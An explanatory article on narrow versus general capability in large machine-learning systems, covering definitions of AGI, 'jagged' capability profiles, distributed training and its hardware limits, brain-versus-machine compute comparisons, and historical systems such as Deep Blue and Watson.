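# Narrow and general capability in machine-learning systems that run on very large hardware

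## What do "narrow" and "general" mean for a machine?

A machine-learning system is a computer program that gets most of its behaviour from data and practice instead of from rules a programmer wrote. The largest run on many thousands of processors at once. Some play chess or predict the shapes of proteins better than any person can, while others converse, write software and do mathematics. Their abilities are very uneven by human standards, and a system that far outdoes people at one task may do badly at another that people find easy.

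Claude, a family of models from Anthropic, gave a good example in November 2026. On the 20th, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found by working with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859, bears on how often prime numbers occur, and was the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). The proof fills about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that four machine checks found no errors. In a statement quoted at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge says that he chose the line of attack and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. Eleven days before the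 announcement, Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, had described how the new Claude Fable 5.2 turned a 1941 poetry course into a website without noticing that the result was "accurate and joyless".

Williams wonders whether the skill behind the proof extends much beyond mathematics and coding. If it does not, a model could prove the hardest theorems and still struggle to plan a wedding. Narrow capability is skill at one task, or a few related tasks, that does not carry over to others. General capability is skill across a wide range of tasks, including ones that nobody built or trained the system for. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, an AI about as able as people across most cognitive work, though people who use the term disagree about nearly every part of that definition.

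### How the machines learn

Nearly all of today's leading systems are neural networks, which consist of layers of units that each do simple arithmetic. A unit multiplies each input number by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a simple function *f* to the sum (a common choice replaces negative numbers with zero). A unit with inputs *x*₁ to *xₙ* therefore outputs *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + … + *wₙxₙ* + *b*). The weights *w* and constants *b* are the network's parameters.

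During training, a program sets the network's parameters automatically. It runs an example through the network, measures how far the output is from the correct one, calculates whether a small increase or decrease in each parameter would reduce the error, adjusts all the parameters accordingly, and moves on to the next example. After training, the parameters normally stay fixed, and people use the finished network, or model, by giving it new inputs.

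A large language model, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude, does most of its training on text, in a stage called pretraining. The network reads part of a passage and assigns a probability to every word that might come next (strictly, every piece of a word). The usual measure of error is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the word that did come next. Raising *p* from 0.1 to 0.5 reduces the error from about 2.3 to about 0.7. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks next-word prediction is a special case among narrow-sounding tasks, because good predictions require considerable knowledge of the world as well as grammar. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, reports that argument alongside the views of people who doubt that learning to predict text is enough to give a machine general intelligence.

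Reinforcement learning usually follows pretraining. The model attempts a problem, a scoring rule determines whether the attempt earns a reward, and training adjusts the parameters to make rewarded behavior more likely. *How 'jagged intelligence' can reframe the AI debate* (Metz, 2026) describes how companies train models this way on thousands of mathematics problems until the models learn the methods that lead to right answers.

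A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. An agent is a model inside software, called a harness, that lets it take actions such as running a program or searching the web. The model uses the result of each action to choose the next one, sometimes for hours.

### Breadth and skill

"Narrow" and "general" describe the breadth of a machine's abilities. Breadth and skill both vary by degree, and a machine can have a lot of one and very little of the other. Musser contrasts the pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models, which were general but could barely form a sentence.

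Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, made a grid out of this. Its rows are levels of performance, meaning how a system compares with people at a given task. Its columns concern generality, meaning the range of tasks on which the system reaches a chosen level of performance. They filled it in as of September 2023, with the warning that the placements were approximate:

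| Level | Skill required | Narrow examples | General examples in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | none | calculator software | people doing piecework through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1, Emerging | equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | SHRDLU, a rule-based program of the early 1970s | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2, Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | none |
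| 3, Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator Dall-E 2 | none |
| 4, Exceptional (at first "Virtuoso") | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue at chess, AlphaGo at Go | none |
| 5, Superhuman | better than everyone | AlphaFold for protein shapes, the chess program Stockfish | none |

The percentiles refer only to people who have the skill, so a system's written English is compared with that of fluent, literate adults. A general system's level is the standard it meets on most tasks, though it may perform much better on a few. ChatGPT in 2023 was Competent at short essays and simple coding, but it was rated Emerging overall because it was weaker at most other tasks, including mathematics.

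Critics have criticized both axes. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, propose five levels of generality where the grid has two columns. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), the grid considers the minimum skill a system shows across tasks, while Kasirzadeh and Gabriel consider how many tasks it has mastered and how varied they are. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) finds the rows underspecified too, and notes that there is no agreed procedure for changing the levels or the choice of benchmarks over time.

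The complaint about the columns applies more to the table than to the underlying definition, which already makes generality a matter of degree. For example, one imaginary system might match the median skilled adult on ninety of a hundred tasks and reach the top one per cent on five, while another matches the median on only forty but reaches the top one per cent on thirty. The first is far more general if the bar is the median, but the second is more general if the bar is the top one per cent. So nobody can say how general a system is without first choosing a bar and a list of tasks, and the list is harder to choose. Morris and colleagues concede that clean classification would need a standard set of tasks, which did not exist when they wrote. In May 2026, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, which builds on their grid, found that existing tests still did not cover the full breadth of human cognition.

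### How "jagged" entered the vocabulary

A single level also doesn't show where a system is strong or weak. This requires a capability profile, which lists a score for each ability. A profile is usually called jagged when its pattern of strengths and weaknesses differs sharply from that of people.

The word goes back to *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a paper by Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues that first appeared in September 2023. It reports an experiment with 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group. Some worked without AI, some with OpenAI's GPT-4, and some with GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting it. One assignment was to invent a product and plan its launch. Consultants with AI finished 12.2 per cent more tasks, worked 25.1 per cent faster and produced work of 40 per cent higher quality, according to a summary of the results, *Dell'Acqua et al. — Navigating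 the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026). The other assignment was a business case that the researchers had designed for the AI to fail, in which the right answer depended on combining a spreadsheet with interviews. Of the consultants without AI, 84.5 per cent got it right, compared with 60.0 and 70.6 per cent in the two groups with AI.

The "frontier" in the title is the line between work that AI help improves and work that it makes worse. It is jagged because tasks that seem similarly difficult can fall on opposite sides of it. The researchers looked for a task that AI help would make worse, so the experiment shows that such tasks exist but not how common they are.

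Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, applied the word "jagged" to the AI itself rather than to the frontier. On 25 July 2024 he posted about "jagged intelligence", giving the example of a leading model that could solve complex mathematics problems but got wrong which of 9.11 and 9.9 is larger. *Phrase* (O'Toole, 2026), a note to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, reports that Ethan Mollick, a co-author of the consultants paper, replied within three minutes with a link to it, and that Karpathy conceded he might have come across it before. Metz credits Karpathy with coining the term, which is right for the two-word phrase, but the consultants paper had already used the metaphor.

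Karpathy was comparing models with people, whose knowledge and problem-solving, he wrote, tend to improve together from birth to adulthood. Jaggedness is always relative to that human pattern. A pocket calculator is more jagged than any chatbot, but nobody minds because nobody expects it to do anything but calculate. Examples of jaggedness also become outdated quickly. Metz notes that many of the weaknesses people pointed out in 2024 and early 2025 were gone by April 2026. Mollick finds that the unevenness in Fable 5.2 no longer consists of simple errors, which he thinks makes it harder to describe.

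### Beating people, doing many things, learning new ones

People often conflate three claims about AI systems, each of which needs its own evidence: that a system beats people at a particular task, that it can do many things, and that it can learn to do new things.

A contest is enough to show that a machine beats people at one task. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, but that did not show whether it could play draughts, let alone hold a conversation.

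Showing that a system can do many things requires testing it on a wide set of tasks. Such a test may show that the system can do many tasks but with little skill, as it did for the language models of 2023. Even if the system does them all well, the results don't show how it acquired its skills. A developer could in principle train a system on a thousand tasks one by one, and it would have a thousand skills but no way to acquire the next. François Chollet, an AI researcher whom Metz quotes, says that AI has "a lot of different skills", which he does not count as general intelligence.

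Evidence of learning has to come from tasks the system cannot have practised, and ideally it includes how much experience the system needed to master them. In a passage that Willison (2025) reposted, Mollick argued that the models of early 2025 differed from calculators because they did a wide range of intellectual work, some of which nobody had specifically trained them for. Doing untrained work is a stronger claim than breadth alone, but a system can do an unfamiliar task without learning it. A language model can pick up a pattern from a few examples in its input, but its parameters don't change, so it loses the new skill when the conversation ends unless the harness has saved notes. Researchers use the term "continual learning" for lasting learning after training. A person, by contrast, is often bad at most of a new job in the first week and good at it a year later. Morris and colleagues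 include learning new skills among the tasks that a general system has to do.

### Rival definitions of AGI

Definitions of AGI differ partly because they rely on different claims from this set. The term first appeared in a 1997 article by Mark Gubrud about military technologies, and Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel made it popular among computer scientists in the 2000s. Morris and colleagues review nine definitions or near-definitions, some of which differ widely. Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig emphasise breadth, and argued in a 2023 essay that the leading language models already were AGI because they could take on an open-ended range of topics and tasks. OpenAI's 2018 charter includes skill as well as breadth, defining AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Murray Shanahan defines it by learning, as a machine that starts out unspecialised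 and can learn as wide a range of tasks as a person can.

GPT-4 met one of these standards and failed another. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig counted it as AGI. Morris and colleagues respond that breadth is not enough without reliability, since a model may write code or do mathematics and still be wrong too often. They rate ChatGPT and its 2023 rivals as "Emerging" and match the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter to "Exceptional", three levels higher, so ChatGPT fell far short of OpenAI's own definition. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores GPT-4 at 27 per cent.

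Some definitions of AGI are even more demanding. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists one that requires a machine to outperform the smartest humans at every cognitive skill. Most people would call that superintelligence, and Agüera y Arcas complains in Musser's article that many people who say AGI now mean either superintelligence or consciousness.

Better models have not ended the argument. When OpenAI released its model Astra on 3 September 2026, the company said that AGI might have arrived or be imminent. Goertzel, who uses Astra, replied that it only does faster what he could do himself. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, objected that a truly intelligent system would not have to take in the whole internet first. Bach is asking for a system that learns from less data, a requirement that appears in neither the charter nor the 2023 essay.

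Mollick sets a lower bar by defining AGI as an AI that matches most human experts at most of the intellectual work one can do on a computer. His definition leaves out the physical world, dealings with other people, and most actual jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many. By that measure he calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI. A later model could meet his definition without meeting the one in OpenAI's charter, because a lot of economically valuable work is physical. However, Morris and colleagues note that OpenAI shut its robotics research division in 2021, so it may never have meant to include robots.

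## How large are these machines, and how do they compare with a brain?

None of those definitions sets a minimum size for the machine, but the systems that come closest to meeting them were trained on thousands of chips at once. A core is a processing unit within a chip that can run its own stream of instructions. An accelerator, such as a GPU or Google's TPU, is a chip that does many multiplications in parallel, which suits neural networks because their computation is mostly multiplication and addition. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. FLOP per second measures a machine's speed, and total FLOP measures how much computation went into training.

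### Google's image network of 2012

Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2012), in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, tested whether a network could learn to recognise faces without labels showing which pictures contained one. They took one frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos and trained the network on these frames for three days, using 1,000 machines with 16,000 cores in total. The network had a billion adjustable connections, while other large networks of the time had around 10 million. It learned by encoding each image and then reconstructing it from the code, so the image itself served as the right answer.

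The team divided the network among 169 machines by region of the image. Each unit in the first layer took its input from a patch only 18 pixels square, so one machine could store the connections for the left side of the image and another the connections for the centre, with little traffic between them.

A single copy of the network would still have had to work through all 10 million images, so the team divided the images into five portions and ran a copy on each. To keep the copies' parameters from diverging, a set of servers stored the current value of every parameter. Each copy fetched the latest values, used 100 images to calculate how each parameter should change, and sent the changes to the servers, which applied them. Because the copies did not wait for one another, a slow machine delayed only its own copy, but a copy could send changes calculated from out-of-date values.

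After training, the researchers searched the network for a single unit whose output separated faces from everything else. The best one was right on 81.7 per cent of 37,000 test images. Answering "no face" every time would have scored 64.8 per cent, and the best of 100,000 simple filters scored 74 per cent. Another unit picked out cats with 74.8 per cent accuracy. The researchers used the same images to choose the best unit and its cut-off as they did to score it, which slightly inflates these figures. A control experiment is more convincing because accuracy on faces fell to 72.5 per cent when they removed the training images in which existing software found a face.

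The team then trained the network further, this time with labels, to sort photographs into 22,000 categories. It got only 15.8 per cent right, though this was a big advance on the previous best of 9.3 per cent. The network was new in that it had learned to detect faces without labels. But despite the large hardware, it was a narrow system, and it was not a good face detector even for 2012, since the team used a free one, from the OpenCV software library, to clean its own data.

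### Splitting the work

Today's training runs still split both the data and the network, but engineers have more ways to cut up the network. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, count four basic methods:

| Method | What each chip stores | What the chips exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | a whole copy of the network, plus a share of the examples | changes to the parameters |
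| Tensor parallelism | a slice of every layer | partial sums within each layer |
| Pipeline parallelism | a few consecutive layers | the output of one group of layers, which is the input of the next |
| Expert parallelism | some of the network's specialised parts | pieces of text on their way to those parts, and the results |

In a typical step with data parallelism, each chip runs its share of the examples through its copy of the network. It then works backwards through the layers to find the gradient, the list of numbers showing how a small change in each parameter would affect the error. The chips average their gradients and make the same adjustment to every copy. Large runs now usually update all the copies at the same time, unlike Google's run with five copies.

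Tensor parallelism splits individual layers across chips. Suppose two chips share a unit with 10,000 inputs. Each chip multiplies 5,000 of the inputs by their weights and adds the results, and the chips then combine their partial sums to get the unit's total. The next layer needs that total, so the chips have to stop and exchange numbers at layer after layer.

With pipeline parallelism, the chips work like an assembly line. The chip with layers 11 to 20 can't start until the chip with layers 1 to 10 has finished, so engineers split each batch of examples into small portions and feed them in one after another. Some chips are still idle while the pipeline fills and empties.

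Expert parallelism applies only to a mixture of experts, a design in which a small router sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese mixture-of-experts model, has 685 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them on any one token, according to NVIDIA's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026). This saves a lot of arithmetic but does not reduce memory use in the same proportion, because every expert has to be ready in case the router sends it a token.

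Spreading a network over more chips does not in itself change what it learns. Mehta (2026), in *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning*, proves that a distributed run makes the same sequence of adjustments as a single device would, apart from rounding, if the chips run in step, average the gradient correctly over the whole batch, and all work from the same values. The extra hardware helps indirectly, by letting people train larger networks on more data in a time they are willing to wait.

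### Why twice the chips give less than twice the speed

Exchanging gradients requires moving a lot of data. By Mehta's formula for the standard method, each of *N* chips sends and receives 2(*N* − 1)/*N* times the size of the full gradient. For a model with 70 billion parameters, at two bytes per number, the gradient is 140 gigabytes. With eight chips, each chip therefore sends and receives 245 gigabytes in every training step.

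As *N* grows, that multiple approaches 2, so the amount of data per chip levels off. Delays keep growing, because messages pass through more switches and longer cables. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) describes the network that Meta built for clusters so large that they often need several buildings. Compared with the delay between two GPUs in the same rack, the delay is 7 times longer between racks in the same zone, 15 times longer between zones and 30 times longer between buildings.

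Engineers therefore split the work so that the chips that exchange the most data are closest together. When Meta trained its earlier Llama 3 model, it used tensor parallelism between the closest chips and data parallelism between the most distant ones, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Chips can also compute while they send data, which hides much of the delay if there is enough arithmetic to do in the meantime. A mixture of experts has less arithmetic to do, since each token uses so few parameters. In a model like DeepSeek-V3, the traffic between experts can take up to 60 per cent of training time if nobody optimises it.

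In *Hardware Scaling Trends and Diminishing Returns in Large-Scale Distributed Training*, Fernandez, Wehrstedt and colleagues (2024) trained a model with 7 billion parameters on different numbers of GPUs, giving each GPU the same amount of work. Output per GPU fell by 37 per cent between 128 and 2,048 GPUs, so sixteen times as many GPUs did about ten times as much work. Power draw per GPU fell by only 6 per cent. The GPUs spent much of the extra time waiting for data, and they used nearly as much electricity while waiting as they did while computing.

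The loss is worse when people add chips to finish a fixed job sooner. With 32 examples per step, 16 GPUs ran at 40 per cent of their top speed and 256 GPUs at under 15 per cent, so sixteen times the chips gave less than six times the speed. Real runs use much larger batches, which helps up to a point. Once a batch gives a good estimate of which way the parameters should move, adding examples improves the estimate very little, and the run needs nearly as many steps as before.

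Training steps must run one after another, because each starts from the parameters that the last one produced. Within a step, each layer needs the output of the layer before it. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph modeled these constraints mathematically for a three-month run on chips like NVIDIA's H100. In their baseline case, moving data starts to waste a serious share of the hardware's capacity above about 10²⁸ FLOP, and a run above 10³¹ FLOP is impossible at any efficiency. Larger batches, or networks with fewer, wider layers, would raise both limits if training worked as well with them. These are theoretical limits for one family of designs, and the lower one is about twenty times the largest publicly known training run.

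Breakdowns also waste time. During 54 days of training the largest Llama 3 model, faulty GPUs interrupted the run 148 times, or nearly three times a day. Software bugs caused another 54 interruptions.

### What fills hundreds of terabytes

Training a model takes much more memory than storing the finished model. In *ZeRO*, Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019) calculate the memory needed for a common setup, in which the network computes with 16-bit numbers and a method called Adam decides how far to move each parameter. Adam needs running averages of each parameter's gradient and of the gradient's square. It also needs a more precise 32-bit copy of the parameter, because many adjustments are too small to register in 16 bits.

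| Stored for each parameter | Bytes | For a trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| The parameter, 16-bit | 2 | 2 TB |
| Its gradient, 16-bit | 2 | 2 TB |
| The parameter again, 32-bit | 4 | 4 TB |
| Adam's two running averages, 32-bit | 8 | 8 TB |
| Total | 16 | 16 TB |

By this count GPT-2, a language model from 2019 with 1.5 billion parameters, takes up 3 gigabytes once trained and at least 24 gigabytes during training. Training a model with 70 billion parameters takes 1,120 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so at least fourteen are needed to hold that much before training begins. Newer methods store some of these numbers in 8 bits or even 4, which lowers the total.

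Training also needs memory for activations, the intermediate outputs of the layers, which the chips store until they work backwards through the network. Rajbhandari and colleagues put these at about 60 gigabytes for a 100-billion-parameter model working on 32 passages at a time. That figure already assumes a method that discards most of the activations and recalculates them later, which adds about a third to the computation. With 3,200 passages at a time, the same model's activations would need 6 terabytes. Temporary buffers take more space, and some memory is left in gaps too small to use. In extreme cases the team's training runs failed for lack of memory when over 30 per cent of it was still free.

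Duplication takes up the most memory, because plain data parallelism stores all 16 bytes of training state per parameter in every copy of the network. *ZeRO* describes a method of the same name that gives each chip a different piece of the training state and lets the chips fetch missing parameters from one another as needed. Split over 1,024 chips, the 16 terabytes for a trillion-parameter model come to 16 gigabytes each. This increases traffic between chips by about 50 per cent, so engineers often compromise by keeping several copies of the state, each split across a group of chips. Trinity Large, an open model described in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), was trained on 2,048 GPUs in groups of 128, with one copy per group and sixteen copies in all.

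Sixteen copies of a trillion-parameter model's training state would fill 256 terabytes, not counting activations. The finished model would need 2 terabytes, less than one per cent of that. A machine's total memory is therefore a poor guide to how much the network has learned, and it doesn't show how fast the machine is either. *TRANSIT* (2026) points out that some training jobs use extra GPUs mainly because the state will not fit on fewer, and that those GPUs may add disproportionately little speed.

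### The largest clusters of 2026

Hundreds of terabytes of memory is no longer remarkable. A hundred thousand H100s, with 80 gigabytes each, have 8,000 terabytes in total, and the largest sites now have much more.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing behind AI, estimates the size of data centres from satellite images, permits and company documents. The largest in its records at the end of November 2026 was SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee. It had computing power equal to 1,475,000 H100 chips, and its computing equipment could draw 1,246 megawatts. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, came second, with the equivalent of 1,019,000 H100s. The record for a single site was the equivalent of about 80,000 H100s in August 2024 and has doubled every seven months since.

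An "H100 equivalent" is a unit of speed, so the count exceeds the actual number of chips when the chips are newer. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) reports that the site had at least 440,000 of NVIDIA's later GB200 and GB300 processors by August. Epoch AI counted those as 1,112,000 H100s, or 2.2 × 10²¹ operations per second on 8-bit numbers. At the same ratio, the November figure comes to about 2.9 × 10²¹. That is a theoretical peak, and arithmetic on 16-bit numbers is slower.

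The power estimates have wide margins of error; Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that about four in five are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The ranking also changes. Early in November, Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, was ahead of Colossus 2 on power. More importantly, a data centre is not a single learning system. SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the software company Cursor all use Colossus 2, and a site can run many jobs at once or answer users' requests instead of training anything.

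The FLOP in a single training run is therefore a better measure of what went into one model. xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI put above 10²⁶ FLOP. The largest run Epoch AI lists is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶. Some of these numbers are little more than informed guesses. Epoch AI labels its figure of 1.5 × 10²⁶ for Claude Opus 4 "speculative" and thinks the true one is probably between 5 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁶.

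A run of 10²⁶ FLOP is large, but it would not occupy a whole site for long. NVIDIA measured 1,233 trillion FLOP per second on each GB300 while training a model of DeepSeek-V3's design. At that rate, 100,000 GB300s would finish the run in a little over nine days. If they lost the same share of their throughput to communication as the GPUs in Fernandez and colleagues' experiment, the run would take fifteen days.

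### How much can a brain store?

A synapse is a junction where one neuron passes signals to another. Synapses vary in strength, and their strength changes with experience, so they are the closest thing in a brain to an artificial neural network's parameters. An estimate of how much they store depends on how many there are and how many distinct strengths each can have.

Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, worked on the second of those numbers. They used electron microscope images to reconstruct a tiny block of a rat's hippocampus, a region involved in memory. In a few places, the same nerve fibre formed two synapses with the same branch of another neuron. Both synapses had received the same signals and sat on the same cell, so they should have been equally strong. Any difference between them would show how imprecisely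 the brain sets a synapse's strength.

The pairs were nearly identical. Volume, which the researchers used as a stand-in for strength, typically varied by about 8 per cent within a pair. Across the whole block, the largest synapses were about sixty times the size of the smallest. An observer could therefore reliably distinguish about 26 sizes, and since 2^4.7 is about 26, each synapse can store about 4.7 bits. A stricter standard of reliability lowers the figure only to 4.5.

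Extending this estimate to people is less certain. The comparison rests on 17 pairs of synapses in one region of the brains of three rats, and synapses elsewhere, or in people, may be more or less precise. The number of synapses in a human brain is also uncertain by a factor of several. Estimates usually range from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵, and Nowinski (2024), in *On human nanoscale synaptome*, also had to allow for wide variation in the published counts. At 4.7 bits per synapse, that range gives roughly 60 to 600 terabytes.

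A brain may be unable to use all of that storage capacity. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* distinguishes between what an ideal observer could read off a synapse and what a network of neurons can store and safely retrieve, and Bartol and colleagues' figure measures the first.

The figure of 4.7 bits, however, covers only a synapse's strength, and the pattern of connections also carries information. Picking out one neuron among some 86 billion takes 37 bits, so a list of the two neurons each synapse joins would need 74 bits per synapse, or about 900 to 9,000 terabytes in all. A more efficient code would need less, because most neurons connect mainly to others nearby. An artificial network needs no such list, because its designers connect its units in a regular pattern.

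### How fast does a brain compute?

For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and compared several ways of making an estimate. The one he trusts most is to estimate how much arithmetic it would take to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce what the brain can do. For example, suppose that 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses each pass on a signal between once every ten seconds and once a second, and that modelling each signal takes 1 to 100 FLOP. Multiplying these gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, the range Carlsmith finds plausible.

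He checked this against other approaches. One scales up from a part of the brain whose job computers can already approximate, such as the retina or the visual cortex. Another uses the brain's energy supply and the laws of physics to set an upper limit. He gives the scaled-up figures less weight because nobody is sure how much of the visual cortex's work an image classifier does. Overall, he thinks 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not enough, and that there is less than a 10 per cent chance that the task needs more than 10²¹.

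These are estimates of what would be enough, and the true minimum could be lower, since a computer need not work the way a brain does. Carlsmith also warns that he is not a neuroscientist and that the experts who agreed to talk may have leaned towards low figures. Computers need fast memory as well, and a commenter on *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that memory speed is a tighter limit than FLOP. The commenter estimates that a model with 10¹⁴ connections would have to read about 10¹⁴ bytes per second, while a good gaming GPU can read about 10¹². Running the model would therefore take about a hundred such cards, regardless of how fast each one computes.

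Thirty years is a little under a billion seconds, so a brain performing 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would perform about 10²⁴ FLOP by the age of thirty.

### The two side by side

| | Human brain | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Adjustable connections | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses | 10¹² parameters, in a trillion-parameter model |
| Storage in those connections | about 60 to 600 TB | 2 TB when finished, 16 TB per copy in training |
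| FLOP per second | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷, with 10¹⁵ as a middle figure | 2.9 × 10²¹ for the whole of Colossus 2, at peak, on 8-bit numbers |
| FLOP spent on learning | 10²² to 10²⁶ in thirty years, with 10²⁴ as a middle figure | 10²⁶ in a large training run |

On the middle figure, a large training run involves about a hundred times as much computation as thirty years of a human life. At the top of Carlsmith's plausible range the two are equal, and at the bottom the training run is ten thousand times larger. If the brain needs 10²¹ FLOP per second, thirty years come to 10³⁰ FLOP and the training run is ten thousand times smaller. These estimates span eight orders of magnitude, but Carlsmith assigns most of the probability to those where a large training run already involves at least as much computation as the thirty years.

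The machine stores less than a brain does. A trillion-parameter model has between a hundredth and a thousandth as many connections as a brain. Most of the memory in a training cluster holds duplicate data and intermediate results, so its hundreds of terabytes can't be compared directly with the brain's 60 to 600.

Some people use comparisons like this one to argue that hardware is no longer the obstacle to general intelligence. Carlsmith, however, stressed that a fast enough computer still needs the right software, which may be very hard to create. The number of FLOP used in a training run also does not determine how general the resulting system is, since 10²⁶ FLOP could be used to train a program that plays only chess.

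The machine compares much worse with a brain on energy. A brain runs on about 20 watts, or about 5 megawatt-hours over thirty years. The GB300s at Colossus 2 draw about 2 kilowatts each, including their share of the server's power. At the speed NVIDIA measured, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would use about 45,000 megawatt-hours, not counting cooling, which is about what 8,500 brains use in thirty years.

Machines also need far more examples than people do. Training a model that uses all its parameters for every token takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so 10²⁶ FLOP is enough to train a trillion-parameter model on about 17 trillion tokens. A person who heard or read 50,000 words a day would take in about 550 million words in thirty years, or about one thirty-thousandth as many. The gap also appears in games. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from Google DeepMind that Carlsmith cites, trained on 4.9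 million games, while a person who played five a day for thirty years would finish about 55,000.

Evolution may explain part of that gap. Natural selection shaped the structure of a newborn's brain over hundreds of millions of years, whereas a network usually starts from random numbers. The brain's thirty-year FLOP total leaves this out, and nobody knows how much to add for it. The machine's total is also incomplete, since it excludes the failed experiments and earlier models from which engineers learned how to do the final run, as well as all the human thought that went into writing the training text.

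It isn't clear that a synapse and a parameter are equivalent. Le and colleagues described their billion-connection network as a million times smaller than the human visual cortex. That would give the visual cortex alone 10¹⁵ synapses, the top of the range for a whole brain, so their ratio is probably too high. It also treats one connection as equal to one synapse. But a parameter gives the same result every time, whereas a synapse often fails to pass on a signal, and Bartol and colleagues calculate that it would have to average over minutes of activity to reach the precision they measured. A language model also applies the same parameters to every token in a passage, whereas a synapse serves only the two neurons it joins. One parameter might therefore do as much as many synapses, but a synapse also has its own chemistry and timing, which might take many parameters to imitate.

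## How did large machines come to beat people at one task and nothing else?

From the 1990s to 2019, the computers that most famously beat people were large machines that researchers had built or trained for a single contest.

### Deep Blue

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in 1997. Most of its chess knowledge came from people, so it was barely a machine-learning system. It had 30 general-purpose processors, each controlling up to 16 chips made only for chess. *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (Hsu, 1999) gives the total as 480 chips.

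A chess program of this kind tries each of its possible moves, the possible replies, the answers to those replies, and so on to a certain depth, and then scores the positions it reaches. It assumes that the opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the program, which allows a shortcut called alpha-beta search. If the program has already found a safe move, and the first reply it examines to another move wins the program's queen, it can reject that other move without examining the remaining replies.

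The score for a chess position is a weighted sum, *w*₁*φ*₁ + *w*₂*φ*₂ + …, where each *φ* is a feature such as the value of the pieces, the shape of the pawns or the safety of the king. People chose the features and set many of the weights by hand. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) describes this design in Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, and a very similar one in Deep Blue. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) also attribute Deep Blue's success to its parallel hardware, its rules for searching some lines more deeply than others, and its database of grandmaster games.

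According to Hsu, IBM could have built a chess machine more than a hundred times faster, because the same type of supercomputer could have thousands of processors. The faster machine would have searched more positions, but nothing in its chips, features or weights would have helped it play another game.

### Watson and the hopes of 2011

Watson was IBM's next big contest project after its chess computer, Deep Blue. It played *Jeopardy!*, an American quiz show with clues on almost any subject. David Ferrucci, who led the project, told KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, that Watson was harder to build because chess, which has exact rules and requires no background knowledge or language, suits a machine better. Ferrucci (2013) recounts that Watson soundly beat two human champions on 14 January 2011, after almost four years of work.

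Watson ran on 90 servers with 2,880 cores and could perform about 80 trillion operations per second. Its memory was 15 terabytes according to IBM Research (2010) and 16 according to IBM (2011). The machine had no outside connection during play, so it had to hold all the text it searched. A single GB300 processor at Colossus 2 does about fifteen times as many operations per second in training, though at lower precision.

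For each clue, the software identified what kind of answer was needed, split complicated clues into parts, and generated many candidate answers. It then searched for evidence for each candidate, scored the evidence in many ways, and combined the scores into a ranking and a confidence level. Different cores could work on different candidates, so they needed to exchange far less data than training a neural network requires.

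In *Building Watson*, Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues (2010) hoped the technology would help professionals make decisions in fields such as health care and compliance. IBM then sold Watson to hospitals, with disappointing results. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent about $62 million on a Watson system for advising cancer doctors and shelved it before it came into regular use. IBM sold much of its Watson Health business in 2022. One difference from the quiz show is that a clue has an agreed answer, so engineers can check at once whether a change to the software helps. Doctors may disagree about the best treatment, and the outcome may take years to appear.

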